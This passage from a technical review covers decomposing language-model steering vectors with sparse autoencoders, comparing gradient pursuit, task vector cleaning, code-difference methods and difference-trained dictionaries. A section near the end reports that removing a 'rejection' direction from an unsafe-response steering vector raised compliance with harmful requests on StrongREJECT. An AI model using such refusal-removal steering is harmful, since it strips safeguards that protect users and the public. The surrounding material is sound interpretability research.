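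Even with a better dictionary, the uniqueness guarantee would cover at most 26 active latents, because any arrangement of 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions includes a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.019. The SAE that Mayne and colleagues used averages 173 active latents. The guarantee covers the worst case, so a code with more than 26 may still be unique, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers have little understanding of whether real SAE dictionaries allow unique sparse codes.

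**The effect on behaviour** is closest to what most users of steering vectors care about. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) chooses coefficients for a small set of latents by their predicted effect on the model's output distribution, and its formula allows negative values. But the model receives only the sum of the chosen directions, so two codes with the same sum have the same effect. Comparing behaviour can rule out a code that reconstructs the vector badly, but it cannot distinguish (5, 0) from (3, −2) in the example with an exact pair. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), which steers with signed combinations of decoder directions, warns that a useful intervention does not show that one latent represents one meaningful concept.

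The two sums for 14004 and 3517 differ enough to make an experiment informative. A researcher could subtract the direction of 14004 in one run, add 0.82 times the direction of 3517 in another, and see which better reproduces the corresponding part of the original vector's effect. The result might depend on the text, because subtracting the direction of 14004 can lower that latent only where it is already active.

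## Searching the dictionary without the encoder

The decoder of an SAE is only a list of directions, so a researcher can ignore the encoder and look for a combination of those directions that adds up to a given vector. This helps show whether a decomposition is bad because the dictionary lacks directions that the vector contains or because the encoder gives those directions the wrong values. The dictionary contains most of the useful directions for task vectors, but the encoder returns them mixed with irrelevant ones. For some contrast vectors, the dictionary lacks directions that the vector contains.

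### The amortisation gap

For a given dictionary, each vector has a sparse code that reconstructs it best. An SAE's encoder estimates that code in a single pass with weights learned in training, an approach statisticians call amortised inference. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's code is than the best one. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return the best code for every activation.

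In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that an ordinary SAE encoder is not flexible enough to always recover the true code when there are more latents than dimensions and two or more can be active at once, even if a slower method could recover it exactly.

A case with three latents in two dimensions shows why. Suppose directions A, B and C lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and there are no biases. Latent A should have the same value for A alone as for A plus any amount of B, so its encoder row must be orthogonal to B and, by the same argument, to C. In a plane, only a row of zeros is orthogonal to both, and it cannot detect A.

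The theorem does not quantify the gap. In synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues supplied the true dictionary and compared ways of finding the codes. An encoder with an extra hidden layer matched the true codes nearly 10% better than an ordinary one, and optimising the code separately for each input did best. The gap looks smaller on real language model activations, judging by how little Engels and colleagues gained from a slower search.

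Those were ordinary activations, which the encoder had learned to handle. A search depends only on the vector and the dictionary, so it should have a larger advantage on unusual inputs. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using synthetic data in which the test set had combinations of features that were kept out of training. They used FISTA, a search that starts from an empty code and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes gave about 97% accuracy in detecting a chosen feature. With a dictionary that an SAE had learned, FISTA did little better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of the learned directions were wrong.

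A better search therefore cannot compensate for a bad dictionary. However, each test vector contained a few features at ordinary strengths. A pooled vector contains many features at reduced strengths, some too weak to pass the encoder's thresholds, so the encoder could cause more of the failure on pooled vectors than it did on this synthetic data.

### How gradient pursuit works

Finding the best sparse code exactly is impractical with thousands of directions, so researchers use approximate searches. Lewis Smith describes one of them, gradient pursuit, in a 2024 Google DeepMind progress update. It builds a code for a vector u one direction at a time and keeps track of the residual r, the part of u that the code does not yet account for:

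r = u − Σ w_i d_i

Here w_i is the coefficient of decoder direction d_i. All the coefficients start at zero, so r starts out equal to u. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Take the dot product of r with every decoder direction, and add the direction with the largest dot product to the active set.
2. Refit the coefficients of the whole active set by changing each w_i by ηg_i, where g_i is the dot product of d_i with r. The step size is η = (c · r)/(c · c), with c = Σ g_i d_i over the active set, which reduces the squared error as much as any step along that line can.
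3. Set any negative coefficient to zero and recompute r.

The search stops after k rounds, so the code has at most k latents. It can have fewer, because the search may choose a direction that is already active.

Suppose the dictionary has only two directions, A and B, each of length one, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The vector is 3A + 2B, which has length 4.5.

| Round | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B | Length of the residual |
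|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.20 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 4.20 | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 3.43 | 1.74 | 0.35 |

The first coefficient is too high because it includes the part of B that overlaps with A. Later rounds correct this. Matching pursuit, an older method, changes a coefficient it has already set only if it chooses the same direction again. Another, orthogonal matching pursuit, solves for all the active coefficients in every round and would reach 3 and 2 in the second round. Smith prefers gradient pursuit because its approximate refit runs much more efficiently on the chips used for machine learning.

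All of these searches can use as many latents as the researcher allows. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that matching pursuit's error keeps falling as it adds terms, whereas a ReLU encoder's error levels off once all its active latents are in use.

Gradient pursuit avoids the encoder bias problem for a contrast vector because it doesn't use the encoder. The researcher has to apply it to v itself, though. Software written for ordinary activations may first subtract the decoder constant b_dec, so the search would reconstruct v − b_dec instead, and the problem of the missing default component would return in another form.

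If the search doesn't allow negative coefficients, it still has difficulty with directions that point against the vector. A researcher can allow negative coefficients and choose directions by the absolute value of the dot product, but then more codes fit about equally well.

Choosing one direction at a time can also favour a blend over its parts. Suppose a vector is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, "cat" and "dog", and the dictionary also has a "pet" direction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to both. The vector's dot products with "cat", "dog" and "pet" are 1, 1 and 1.4, so the search picks "pet", which alone accounts for 98% of the vector's squared length. That may be a fair summary of an average over cat and dog prompts, but it would be wrong if the model had never represented "pet" in any of them.

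Smith also tested gradient pursuit on ordinary activations. With the same number of latents, its reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better than the encoder's did. It did very badly with a random dictionary of the same size, so the search cannot succeed with any set of directions. The two methods' values mostly agreed for strongly active latents but were barely correlated for weak ones. A reader of the update suspected that the improvement came from uninterpretable adjustments to these weak latents, and proposed rounding small values to zero to see if it disappeared. Smith had inspected a few latents by hand and found no obvious difference in interpretability, but did not recommend replacing encoders without a closer study. Whether the adjustments are interpretable matters more for averaged vectors, since averaging turns many strong latents into weak ones.

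### The experiments of 2024

In the same Google DeepMind update, Conmy and Nanda used an SAE to study two steering vectors in GPT-2 XL. The first was the activation for "Anger" minus the activation for "Calm" at layer 20. They encoded only the "Anger" side and found that its strongest latent, which made up 16% of the sum of all latent values, fired on angry text. Adding that latent's direction produced more angry completions than adding the original vector, at the same level of damage to the model's predictions.

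The dictionary had a direction for anger, but this result doesn't test the encoder on an unusual vector, because the encoder's input was an activation from a real prompt. The best completions also required scaling that direction to more than 30 times the value the encoder had given it, so the encoder's value is weak evidence of how the original vector worked.

The wedding vector, the difference between a prompt about constantly talking about weddings and its negation, was harder. Conmy and Nanda could interpret nearly all of the largest latents on the positive side after setting aside those that fire on most tokens, but a vector built from only the interpretable ones steered noticeably worse than the original. Also subtracting the three or five strongest latents found only on the negative prompt improved the steering a great deal, although they could not explain why. They found the SAE most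 useful for editing the original vector, which contained two directions for blank spaces that came from padding the prompts to equal length. Removing those directions improved the steering.

Later that year, another team applied gradient pursuit to steering vectors from Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Two latents preserved the effect of a refusal vector without lowering the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and four did slightly better. Both latents fired on refusals or apologies. FISTA and subtracting average codes gave the same pair. This agreement is encouraging, but the test used only 100 prompts and a single model as judge, and performance fell with more latents or fewer. The team also estimated the refusal vector indirectly rather than by averaging activations, so the result shows that a search can work, but not that it works on an averaged vector.

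The sycophancy vector was an ordinary contrast vector, built from pairs of multiple-choice answers. Gradient pursuit with three latents produced a weaker version of it. When the model was steered with this version and asked to agree that everyone should eat candy for every meal, it sometimes agreed at first and then said this was a bad idea. One of the three latents seemed to fire on repeated phrases and another on multiple-choice text after the answer. The repeated-phrase latent also fired most strongly on the correct option for 56.1% of MMLU questions, not far below the model's own accuracy of 68.8%, but this pattern did not hold on TruthfulQA.

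These latents could be real parts of the vector. Multiple-choice pairs may well differ in correctness and format as well as in sycophancy, and if so, a list without a clear "sycophancy" latent is informative. The reconstruction is still poor, because it loses much of the behaviour. In Gemma and Gemma 2, the team found no sparse combination that reproduced sycophancy steering at all.

### When the dictionary is at fault

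The choice of training text can determine whether a dictionary contains the right direction. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a 2024 forum post, compares two SAEs for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had the same design, 32,768 latents and the same amount of training, but one was trained on The Pile and the other on conversations with chatbots. The test vector was the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones.

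For each SAE, the researchers ranked the latents by how much their average values differed between the two sets of instructions. They then fitted new coefficients, positive or negative, to the directions of the top k latents to reconstruct the vector. A single latent from the chat SAE did better than 32 latents from the Pile SAE. The chat SAE's top latents were also clearly related to refusal, while one of the Pile SAE's top three fired on newlines in text about chemistry.

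The ranking used the encoder, so this doesn't test the dictionary alone. But the researchers also compared the vector with every decoder direction, which doesn't involve the encoder, and the closest match in the chat dictionary was much closer than the closest in the Pile dictionary. A more thorough search of the Pile dictionary therefore couldn't have found a single direction that matched as well.

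The difference between one latent and 32 would have been hard to predict from the usual measures of quality. On chat text, the two SAEs explained 81% and 75% of the variance, a far smaller difference.

A dictionary trained on suitable data can decompose contrast vectors well if the search allows negative coefficients. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. They averaged the activations over all the image tokens in each picture, then over pictures of the same kind of object, and subtracted one kind's average from another's. Adding the resulting vector made the model describe one object as the other. When steered towards "pizza", the model described a picture of hay bales on a farm as a picnic.

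They then discarded the encoder and optimised a signed combination of decoder directions to have high cosine similarity to the contrast vector and few non-zero coefficients. About 20 latents steered roughly as well as the full vector, and fewer than 100 approximated it closely. Random vectors needed more latents, which shows that the dictionary suited the contrast vectors in particular. Latents with positive coefficients fired on pictures of the target object, and latents with negative coefficients, which a non-negative code leaves out, fired on pictures of the original object.

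Ordinary activations used only five latents on average in these SAEs, so a contrast vector that needs 20 to 100 is much less sparse, as one would expect from averaging over varied pictures. If the same ratio held for the Gemma 2 2B dictionary, where ordinary activations use 173 latents, a faithful code could need several hundred or more, too many to read carefully.

### Task vectors and task vector cleaning

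Kharlapenko and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of methods, using task vectors, which are pooled vectors rather than differences. Their main model was Gemma 1 2B, and their 23 tasks included finding antonyms, naming capitals, changing tenses and translating words. They took each task vector from the arrow tokens at layer 12 and added it at the arrow of a prompt with no examples. They judged each reconstruction by how much it reduced the model's loss on the correct answer.

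Passing a task vector through the encoder activated more than ten latents on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstruction had noticeably less effect than the original vector. Gradient pursuit also failed to preserve the vector's effect, whether limited to 5 or 20 latents.

They therefore developed task vector cleaning, which uses the model's behaviour to choose the coefficients. It starts with the code θ that the encoder gives for the task vector. The decoder turns θ into a vector, and the researcher adds that vector at the arrow of 24 prompts without examples. The method then adjusts θ to minimise

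L(θ) = NLL(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁

NLL is the negative log-probability of the correct answers, so it falls as the model gets better at the task. The other term penalises the total size of the coefficients, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. A latent that does not help the model answer adds to the penalty without lowering the NLL, so its coefficient shrinks towards zero. The process ends when the number of active latents has stayed the same for 50 steps, which took 100 to 200 steps, or about 40 seconds, for Gemma 1. The researchers then evaluated the result on 24 new pairs.

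Cleaning removed 50 to 80% of the active latents while keeping the task vector's effect, across Gemma 1 2B, Phi-3 and two sizes of Gemma 2. The cleaned vector often did better than the original. Gradient pursuit rarely improved on the original, and cleaning beat it almost every time. Cleaning worked best with SAEs that used more latents per token, which agrees with Smith's finding that less sparse SAEs learned better dictionaries, even for codes with few latents.

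Many of the surviving latents were obviously related to the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues call the clearest ones task-execution features. In ordinary text, such a latent fires just before the model would complete the task. The one for antonyms fires on "and" in "hot and cold", before "cold" appears. Adding the direction of a single task-execution latent usually improved one task without affecting unrelated ones. Translation tasks were an exception, because several of them shared a general translation latent and needed another to specify the language.

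The dictionary therefore contained directions that could reproduce most of the task vector's effect, and in most cases the encoder's code already included them. But the encoder returned them along with many others, at the wrong strengths.

### Does cleaning explain the original vector?

The cleaning loss depends only on the model's behavior, not on whether the new vector resembles the averaged vector. Many different vectors might produce the same behavior, so the researchers could train a good task vector from scratch and learn nothing about what the averaged one contained.

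Some of the results fit this objection, since a cleaned vector that outperforms the original is not the same vector. More direct evidence comes from early work with a first version of the method, which Mayne and colleagues mention under the name sparse SAE task vector fine-tuning. In Phi-3 Mini, cleaned vectors worked at much earlier layers than the originals did. In Gemma 1 2B, vectors averaged at the output tokens usually had no useful effect, but cleaned versions often did. In those cases, the cleaned version can't explain why the original works, because the original has no useful effect.

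Other results suggest that the starting vector still matters. In the same early work, cleaning failed when it began from random coefficients instead of the encoder's code. A random start is a weak control, though, because it may fail just by activating thousands of unrelated latents. A stronger control would clean the code of an antonym vector using the loss for naming capitals. If that produced a good capitals vector, the starting code would matter very little.

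The best evidence against the objection comes from the original prompts. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ran the SAE on few-shot prompts, 89.8% of the total activation of the task-execution latents fell on arrow tokens, the positions that went into the average. The cleaning loss never used those prompts, so it could not have produced this pattern. They also found task-detection latents, which fire where a prompt completes an example of a task. Removing the directions of these latents from the model's activations made the matching task-execution latents much weaker. The task-execution latents are therefore part of how the model handles real few-shot prompts, and the average over those prompts must contain some of each task-execution latent.

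Cleaning is therefore good evidence that a latent it keeps is in the original vector, provided the latent also fires on the original prompts. It doesn't reliably show how much of that latent the vector contains, because the loss sets the coefficients. It also gives almost no evidence about the latents it removes, which may be encoder mistakes or real contents of the vector that don't affect the task.

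That limits its use for finding confounds. If the corrigibility vector contains a direction for computer science that does not affect the loss, cleaning would delete it, and a researcher looking for confounds would not see it in the list. The deletion would be welcome if the goal were only a better steering vector.

### Why the methods succeeded on different vectors

| Vector and model | Method | Latents used | Effect on behaviour |
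|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, GPT-2 XL | Strongest latent on one prompt | 1 | Better than the original |
| Weddings, GPT-2 XL | Interpretable latents chosen by hand | Several | Worse |
| Refusal, Phi-3 Mini | Gradient pursuit | 2 to 4 | Kept |
| Sycophancy, Phi-3 Mini | Gradient pursuit | 3 | Weaker |
| Image classes, LLaVA-NeXT | Signed search | About 20 | Roughly kept |
| Tasks, Gemma 1 2B | Gradient pursuit | 5 or 20 | Weaker |
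| Tasks, Gemma 1 2B | Cleaning | 50 to 80% fewer than the encoder's code | Kept or better |

Only the two rows on Gemma 1 2B compare methods on the same vectors with the same dictionary. The other differences could come from the models, the SAEs or how each team measured success, so the explanations below are tentative.

The default component is probably the main reason gradient pursuit failed on task vectors. A pooled vector keeps that component, and gradient pursuit picks latents to reduce the total error, whatever its source. If a pooled vector has length 80 and its task-specific part has length 10, the task makes up less than 2% of the squared length, so the search would use its first terms to fit everything else. In some of the early experiments on Phi-3 Mini, roughly the first 30 latents it picked fire on most text, so a limit of 5 or 20 would have stopped the search before it reached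 the task. Subtracting b_dec first helps only to the extent that b_dec contains the default component.

Contrast vectors do not have this problem, which fits the better results for refusal and image classes. A simple test would be to subtract the mean activation on general few-shot prompts from each task vector and run gradient pursuit again. If five latents were now enough, most of cleaning's advantage would have come from ignoring the default component rather than from using the model's behaviour.

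The concept also matters, since anger and refusal each had one or two latents of their own and a short list could capture them. Sycophancy involves a user's opinion, a correct answer and a choice between them, and a dictionary may have no single direction for that. The training text could also explain why sycophancy went slightly better in Phi-3 than in Gemma. The Phi-3 SAEs were trained on instructions and responses, while the team's SAEs for Gemma 1 were trained on web pages, and the Qwen experiment shows how much the training text can change a dictionary.

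Reconstruction error is also an imperfect guide to how a vector affects the model's behaviour. A small part of a vector may have a strong effect and a large part almost none, as the blank-space directions in the wedding vector illustrate. Gradient pursuit weights each part by its squared length, regardless of its effect on the model. That is the right objective for a researcher who wants to know everything a vector contains, even if the resulting list steers badly. Kharlapenko and colleagues wanted the parts that perform the task, so an objective based on the task loss was the better choice.

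## Encoding before averaging, and training a dictionary on differences

A researcher who still has the prompts behind a contrast vector can encode each prompt's activation separately, average the codes on each side, and subtract one average from the other. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations. Alternatively, the researcher can train a new SAE on differences between activations, which makes a difference the ordinary input. Subtracting codes takes little compute and keeps the existing dictionary, including its gaps. A new dictionary can fit the vector more closely, but it describes only the dataset it was trained on.

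### What subtracting codes leaves out

Define the reconstruction error of an activation a as ε(a) = a − â. Then, whatever the encoder does,

a = b_dec + Σ f_i(a) d_i + ε(a)

Averaging this over each set of prompts and subtracting gives

v = Σ Δf_i d_i + Δε

Here Δf_i is latent i's average value on the positive prompts minus its average on the negative ones, and Δε is the same difference for the errors. The decoder constant b_dec appears once in each average and cancels. As in the toy autoencoder, encoding before averaging avoids the encoder bias problem and lets the coefficients Δf_i be negative.

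The equation is exact, so Δε is everything that the code fails to explain. If each side has N independent prompts, and the errors on each side have variance s_ε² around their mean, then

E|Δε|² = |δ|² + 2s_ε²/N

where δ is the true difference between the two classes' mean errors. Suppose the random part of the error has length 30 and the true gap between the classes has length 10. With 100 prompts a side, random error contributes 18 to the squared length of Δε, compared with 100 for the gap. With 1,000 prompts it contributes 1.8. More prompts do nothing to δ.

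A missing dictionary direction is one source of δ. If the dictionary has no direction for consent, and consent has strength 4 in every corrigible answer and 0 in every other answer, then δ contains 4 units of consent however many prompts there are. Engels and colleagues found that SAE error is partly a linear function of the activation, which suggests that this is common. If that linear function is a matrix B, the linear part of the error contributes B times the true gap to δ. This contribution could be small for one concept and large for another in the same SAE.

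Shrinkage is a more benign source of Δε. The toy contrast vector contains cat at +4 and dog at −4, but subtracting codes gives +3 and −3 because the content latents have a bias of −1. This leaves a Δε of +1 cat and −1 dog, or 6% of the vector's squared length. The latents are the right ones, but their sizes are wrong. A researcher can distinguish shrinkage from a gap in the dictionary by comparing Δε with the decoded part of the vector, Σ Δf_i d_i. The SAE has probably underestimated the sizes if the two point the same way, while the dictionary has probably missed something if they are at right angles.

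An accurate code may still be too long to read, since a latent gets a non-zero entry if its average activations on the positive and negative prompts differ at all. Researchers therefore rank the entries. Ranking by Δf gives equal weight to a latent that fires at 50 on one positive prompt in a hundred and a latent that fires at 0.5 on all of them, if neither fires on the negative prompts. The first may reflect a single odd prompt, and dividing Δf by the variance would favour the second.

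In the 2024 experiments on Phi-3 Mini, subtracting codes and gradient pursuit picked out the same two refusal latents, which provides a small check on the largest entries. This agreement was not guaranteed, because the codes came from harmful and harmless prompts, while the refusal vector came from comparing the original model's weights with those of a version edited to stop refusing. However, the check covers only which two latents rank highest, for one concept in one model.

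### Steering vectors built from code differences

Most researchers who subtract codes want a better steering vector, and they edit the difference before using it. Soo, Teng and Balaganesh (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, start from the difference of average codes in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using layer 12 SAEs with 16,384 latents. They delete latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens (these otherwise dominate the difference) and latents that respond most strongly to the beginning-of-sequence token. They then keep a chosen number of the largest positive and negative entries.

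The method finds a vector that should produce the desired changes in the SAE's latents, rather than decoding the result. It does this with an "effect approximator", a linear function from earlier work that predicts how adding a vector will change those latents. A language model judged 100 short completions per vector on behaviour and coherence, and the score is the product of the two. The new vectors beat the plain contrast vector on all nine goals in the 2B model but on only five of the nine in the 9B model.

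Much of the gain may come from the approximator. In the 2B model, adding the decoder direction of one hand-picked latent scored 0.14 on average. Using the approximator to target that latent scored 0.37, and targeting the filtered code difference scored 0.47. The plain contrast vector scored 0.22.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, make a smaller change. Their method, SDCV, keeps the k latents whose averages differ most between the two sets, sets the others to zero in every code, decodes, and adds each activation's original reconstruction error back. They compute the contrast vector from the results. By the equation above, this vector equals the original one minus the contributions of the discarded latents:

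v_SDCV = v − Σ Δf_i d_i, summed over the discarded latents

SDCV keeps Δε in full and removes only the smallest code differences. In Llama 3.1 8B, k ranged from 1,000 to 10,000. A good result is therefore little evidence that a readable list of latents could replace the vector.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* also compares code-based steering with the plain contrast vector. Its simplest method chooses latents by how much their averages differ between the two sides of the contrast, then weights each latent by the higher of its two averages. A latent that averages 10 on one side and 9 on the other gets a weight of 10, although the difference is 1. The table shows each method's scores averaged over all the goals, behaviours or tasks tested, and for SDCV also over four values of k.

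| Method | Model | Plain contrast vector | Vector built from codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soo and colleagues (score from 0 to 1) | Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Soo and colleagues (score from 0 to 1) | Gemma 2 9B | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| SDCV (gain over no steering) | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 points | 21.8 points |
| SDCV (gain over no steering) | Gemma 2 2B | 10.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Latents with the largest differences (success rate) | Llama 2 7B | 58.8% | 69.7% |
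| Latents with the largest differences (success rate) | Gemma 2 2B | 57.9% | 59.7% |

The SDCV gains are too small to mean much, because each behaviour had 50 test questions and one question is worth 2 points. Zhao and colleagues emphasise the best k for each behaviour, but choosing k on the test questions favours their method. They also found that amplifying the discarded latents generally made steering worse. This suggests that those latents don't help, but it doesn't suggest that removing them at their normal size makes a noticeable difference.

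The Llama 2 result is larger, though the output was somewhat less fluent on the sentiment task. The size of the difference only imperfectly predicted which latents matter. When the researchers replaced the lower half of the top 100 latents in Gemma 2 2B with random picks from ranks 50 to 150, some of these sets steered better. They attribute this partly to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar latents, some of which rank low.

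*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* includes a baseline, SAE-CAA, that makes the most literal use of a code difference. It keeps the largest positive and negative entries, decodes them and scales the result to length one. The paper's own method ranks latents by their predicted effect on the pattern of latent firing. In a safety test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it scored higher overall than either SAE-CAA or a modified SDCV. Its top choices were not concentrated among latents that fire much more often on one side. Of the ten most influential, six responded to phrases such as "Thank you for sharing" rather than anything directly about safety.

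*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) keeps even less of the code. It takes the latents that increase most from neutral text to text showing the behaviour and adds their decoder directions with equal weights, which discards the coefficients' sizes and all the negative entries. The paper studies which tokens to steer, so it holds the direction fixed and doesn't compare it with a plain contrast vector.

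### Does the new vector explain the old one?

Like task vector cleaning, these methods improve on the original vector by changing it, so their success can't show what the original contained. A short list of features that steers well is a good way to build a new vector, but it only partly describes the original.

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model* (Xie, 2025) gives an example of the gap. Xie looked for latents that were often among the most active at the end of a prompt with an instruction, but not at the end of the same prompt without it. For instructions to answer in JSON, this search removed two general programming latents and left three that an automatic labelling system had described as related to JSON. With no instruction in the prompt, steering the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with the mean activation difference produced correct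 formatting 97.6% of the time. Steering with each of the three latents alone produced it 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of the time.

With instructions to write in lowercase, by contrast, steering with either of two latents that had no obvious connection to lowercase produced it 91.1% and 92.2% of the time, close to the 95.6% for the mean difference. So a latent's label doesn't reliably indicate whether it will reproduce a vector's effect. Xie steered with one latent at a time, so the JSON vector might still be a combination of the three JSON latents and others.

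The equation suggests a more direct test, which is to steer with the decoded part Σ Δf_i d_i in one run and the remainder Δε in another, each at the size it has in the original vector. If the decoded part reproduces the effect and Δε does almost nothing, the full code accounts for the vector's effect. The researcher can then remove latents from the code to see when the effect begins to weaken. If Δε steers the model by itself, the dictionary is missing something that contributes to the effect, and ranking its latents differently won't recover it.

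### Steering Vector Dissection

When the dictionary does lack something, a researcher can train a new one on the differences themselves. Hiramatsu and colleagues tested their version, Steering Vector Dissection, on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, at layers halfway and three-quarters of the way through each model. They contrasted biomedical answers with general ones, and the most unsafe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with the safe ones. They sampled 8,192 prompts with responses from each dataset.

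The method requires many individual differences, but the two sets contain different texts, so there are no natural pairs. From each positive activation, the researchers subtract the negative activation in the same batch with the highest cosine similarity to it. An activation reflects both its token and the surrounding text, so subtracting a similar one should cancel much of the token's contribution and leave the difference in context.

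They then train a BatchTopK SAE on these differences, with three changes from common practice:

- The SAE has only 16 latents, of which an average of four are active per input.
- The decoder has no constant term, so every reconstruction is a non-negative sum of the 16 directions and nothing else.
- The researchers don't subtract the mean of the training data, because that mean is close to what they want to decompose.

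A dictionary this small avoids one of the problems with general SAEs. Sixteen directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, in which case any vector formed from them has only one set of coefficients. The same vector then can't be read as both "less of one latent" and "more of its opposite".

To interpret a direction, the researchers steer the model with it and ask a language model to describe how the responses changed. Judges then filter the directions by deciding whether each description is relevant to the positive dataset, scoring how well it predicts the effect on new instructions, and voting out duplicates. Of the 128 directions from the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer, 36 survived. At the later layer of Qwen, the surviving biomedical directions concerned cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and diseases. The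 unsafe dictionaries produced directions for hacking, explosives, propaganda and emotional manipulation, among others.

The main measure of success is consistency. A judge names the most prominent concept that steering added to each of 128 responses, and the score is the average similarity between those concepts. The surviving directions scored higher on average than the contrast vector in seven of the eight combinations. For unsafe responses at the earlier layer of Llama, the surviving directions averaged 0.55 and the contrast vector scored 0.19. In the exception, the contrast vector already pushed almost all responses towards cyberattacks.

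This measure favours narrow directions. A direction for explosives will be more consistent than a vector for unsafe text in general, whether or not it is a real part of that vector. The filters also select for consistency, and Hiramatsu and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the SAE's directions with 16 randomly chosen individual differences. Only 13 of these passed the filters across the eight combinations, but they still beat the contrast vector in five of the seven combinations where any passed. The SAE's directions beat the random ones in six of seven. The SAE therefore does help, mainly by producing more usable candidates.

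Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that finds perpendicular directions accounting for as much of the data as possible, did about as well as the SAE on consistency, but its directions for the unsafe data were less often about harmful content. For unsafe responses at the earlier layer of Qwen, both methods gave 7 survivors with 16 directions and 8 with 32. With 64 and 128 directions, the SAE gave 18 and 33 survivors, while SVD gave 7 and 11. The SAE's concepts also became more specific as the number of directions grew.

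### Removing an unwanted component

The most informative result was that, in both models, the dictionaries for unsafe responses included unwanted directions that made the model call a request illegal or avoid giving the requested details. Because the latents can't be negative, these directions are part of what distinguishes unsafe activations from safe ones, rather than something unsafe activations lack. This could explain why adding the "unsafe" contrast vector did little to make the models comply with harmful requests.

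To test this, Hiramatsu and colleagues removed the vector's component along one rejection direction, rescaled the remainder to length one and steered with it. The table gives scores on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures how far responses comply with harmful requests.

| Model and layer | No steering | Contrast vector | Rejection direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
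| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The increase was large at Qwen's earlier layer, modest at Llama's, and small or absent at the later layers. A second SAE with a different random seed gave similar results at the earlier layers (0.373 for Qwen and 0.106 for Llama). Removing the rejection directions found by singular value decomposition had less effect at those layers (0.107 and 0.015).

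This is better evidence about the original vector than a consistency score, because the decomposition led to a prediction about that vector and the experiment confirmed it in the earlier layers. It has two weaknesses. First, scaling the remainder back to unit length strengthens everything else in the vector. If the rejection direction had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the vector, the rest would become 15% stronger, and some of the extra compliance could come from that. Removing a different direction with a similar cosine would be a useful control. Second, the projection also removes the parts of other components that lie along the rejection direction, so it doesn't test the coefficient the SAE assigned.

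### The average is still an unusual input

Training on differences solves the problem of the missing default component, but the SAE is still trained on single differences and then applied to a contrast vector that averages many. Hiramatsu and colleagues found that their contrast vectors were much shorter than the training differences, so they scaled the vectors up before encoding. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, which leaves about 8% of the squared length unexplained. Between 9 and 14 of the 16 latents were active, compared with four for a typical training input.

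The average is still unusual, since it needs two to three times as many latents as its parts do. The high cosine is also less impressive than it looks. Because the researchers didn't centre the training data, the average difference is one of the main things the SAE has to reconstruct. The SAE could also capture the direction of the average well while dividing it among the latents in the wrong proportions.

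Encoding each difference separately and averaging the codes would avoid both the rescaling and the unusual input. The error formula still applies, with no decoder constant to cancel. But the result would describe the average of the paired differences, which may differ from the ordinary contrast vector because several positive activations can share one nearest neighbour, so that some negative activations count many times and others not at all.

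### When sparse differences reveal single concepts

Nothing so far guarantees that each direction in a difference dictionary corresponds to a single concept. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) prove such a guarantee for pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts at once. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts and share two. The autoencoder's input is the difference between the two texts' final-layer activations at the last token. Its latents can be negative because it has no ReLU or threshold, and a limit on their average magnitude encourages sparsity.

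The proof assumes that the model represents concepts linearly. The concepts that vary must have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than the activation has dimensions. The changes must be diverse enough that, for any concept, each of the others changes in some pair where that concept stays fixed, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously. The autoencoder must have exactly one latent per varying concept, and its sparsity limit must equal the true average number of concepts that change. Under these conditions, each decoder direction matches one concept, up to the order and scale of the latents.

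An example with two concepts shows how sparsity can distinguish between dictionaries. Suppose a third of the pairs change only A, a third change only B, and a third change both by varying amounts. A dictionary of A and B needs 4/3 latents per pair on average. A dictionary of A and A + B can also rebuild every pair, but it needs two latents for a change in B alone, one positive and one negative. Its average is 5/3, so the sparsity limit rules it out. The amounts have to vary because if A and B always changed equally when they changed together, the second dictionary would need only one latent for those pairs. Both averages would then be 4/3, and sparsity would not distinguish the two dictionaries.

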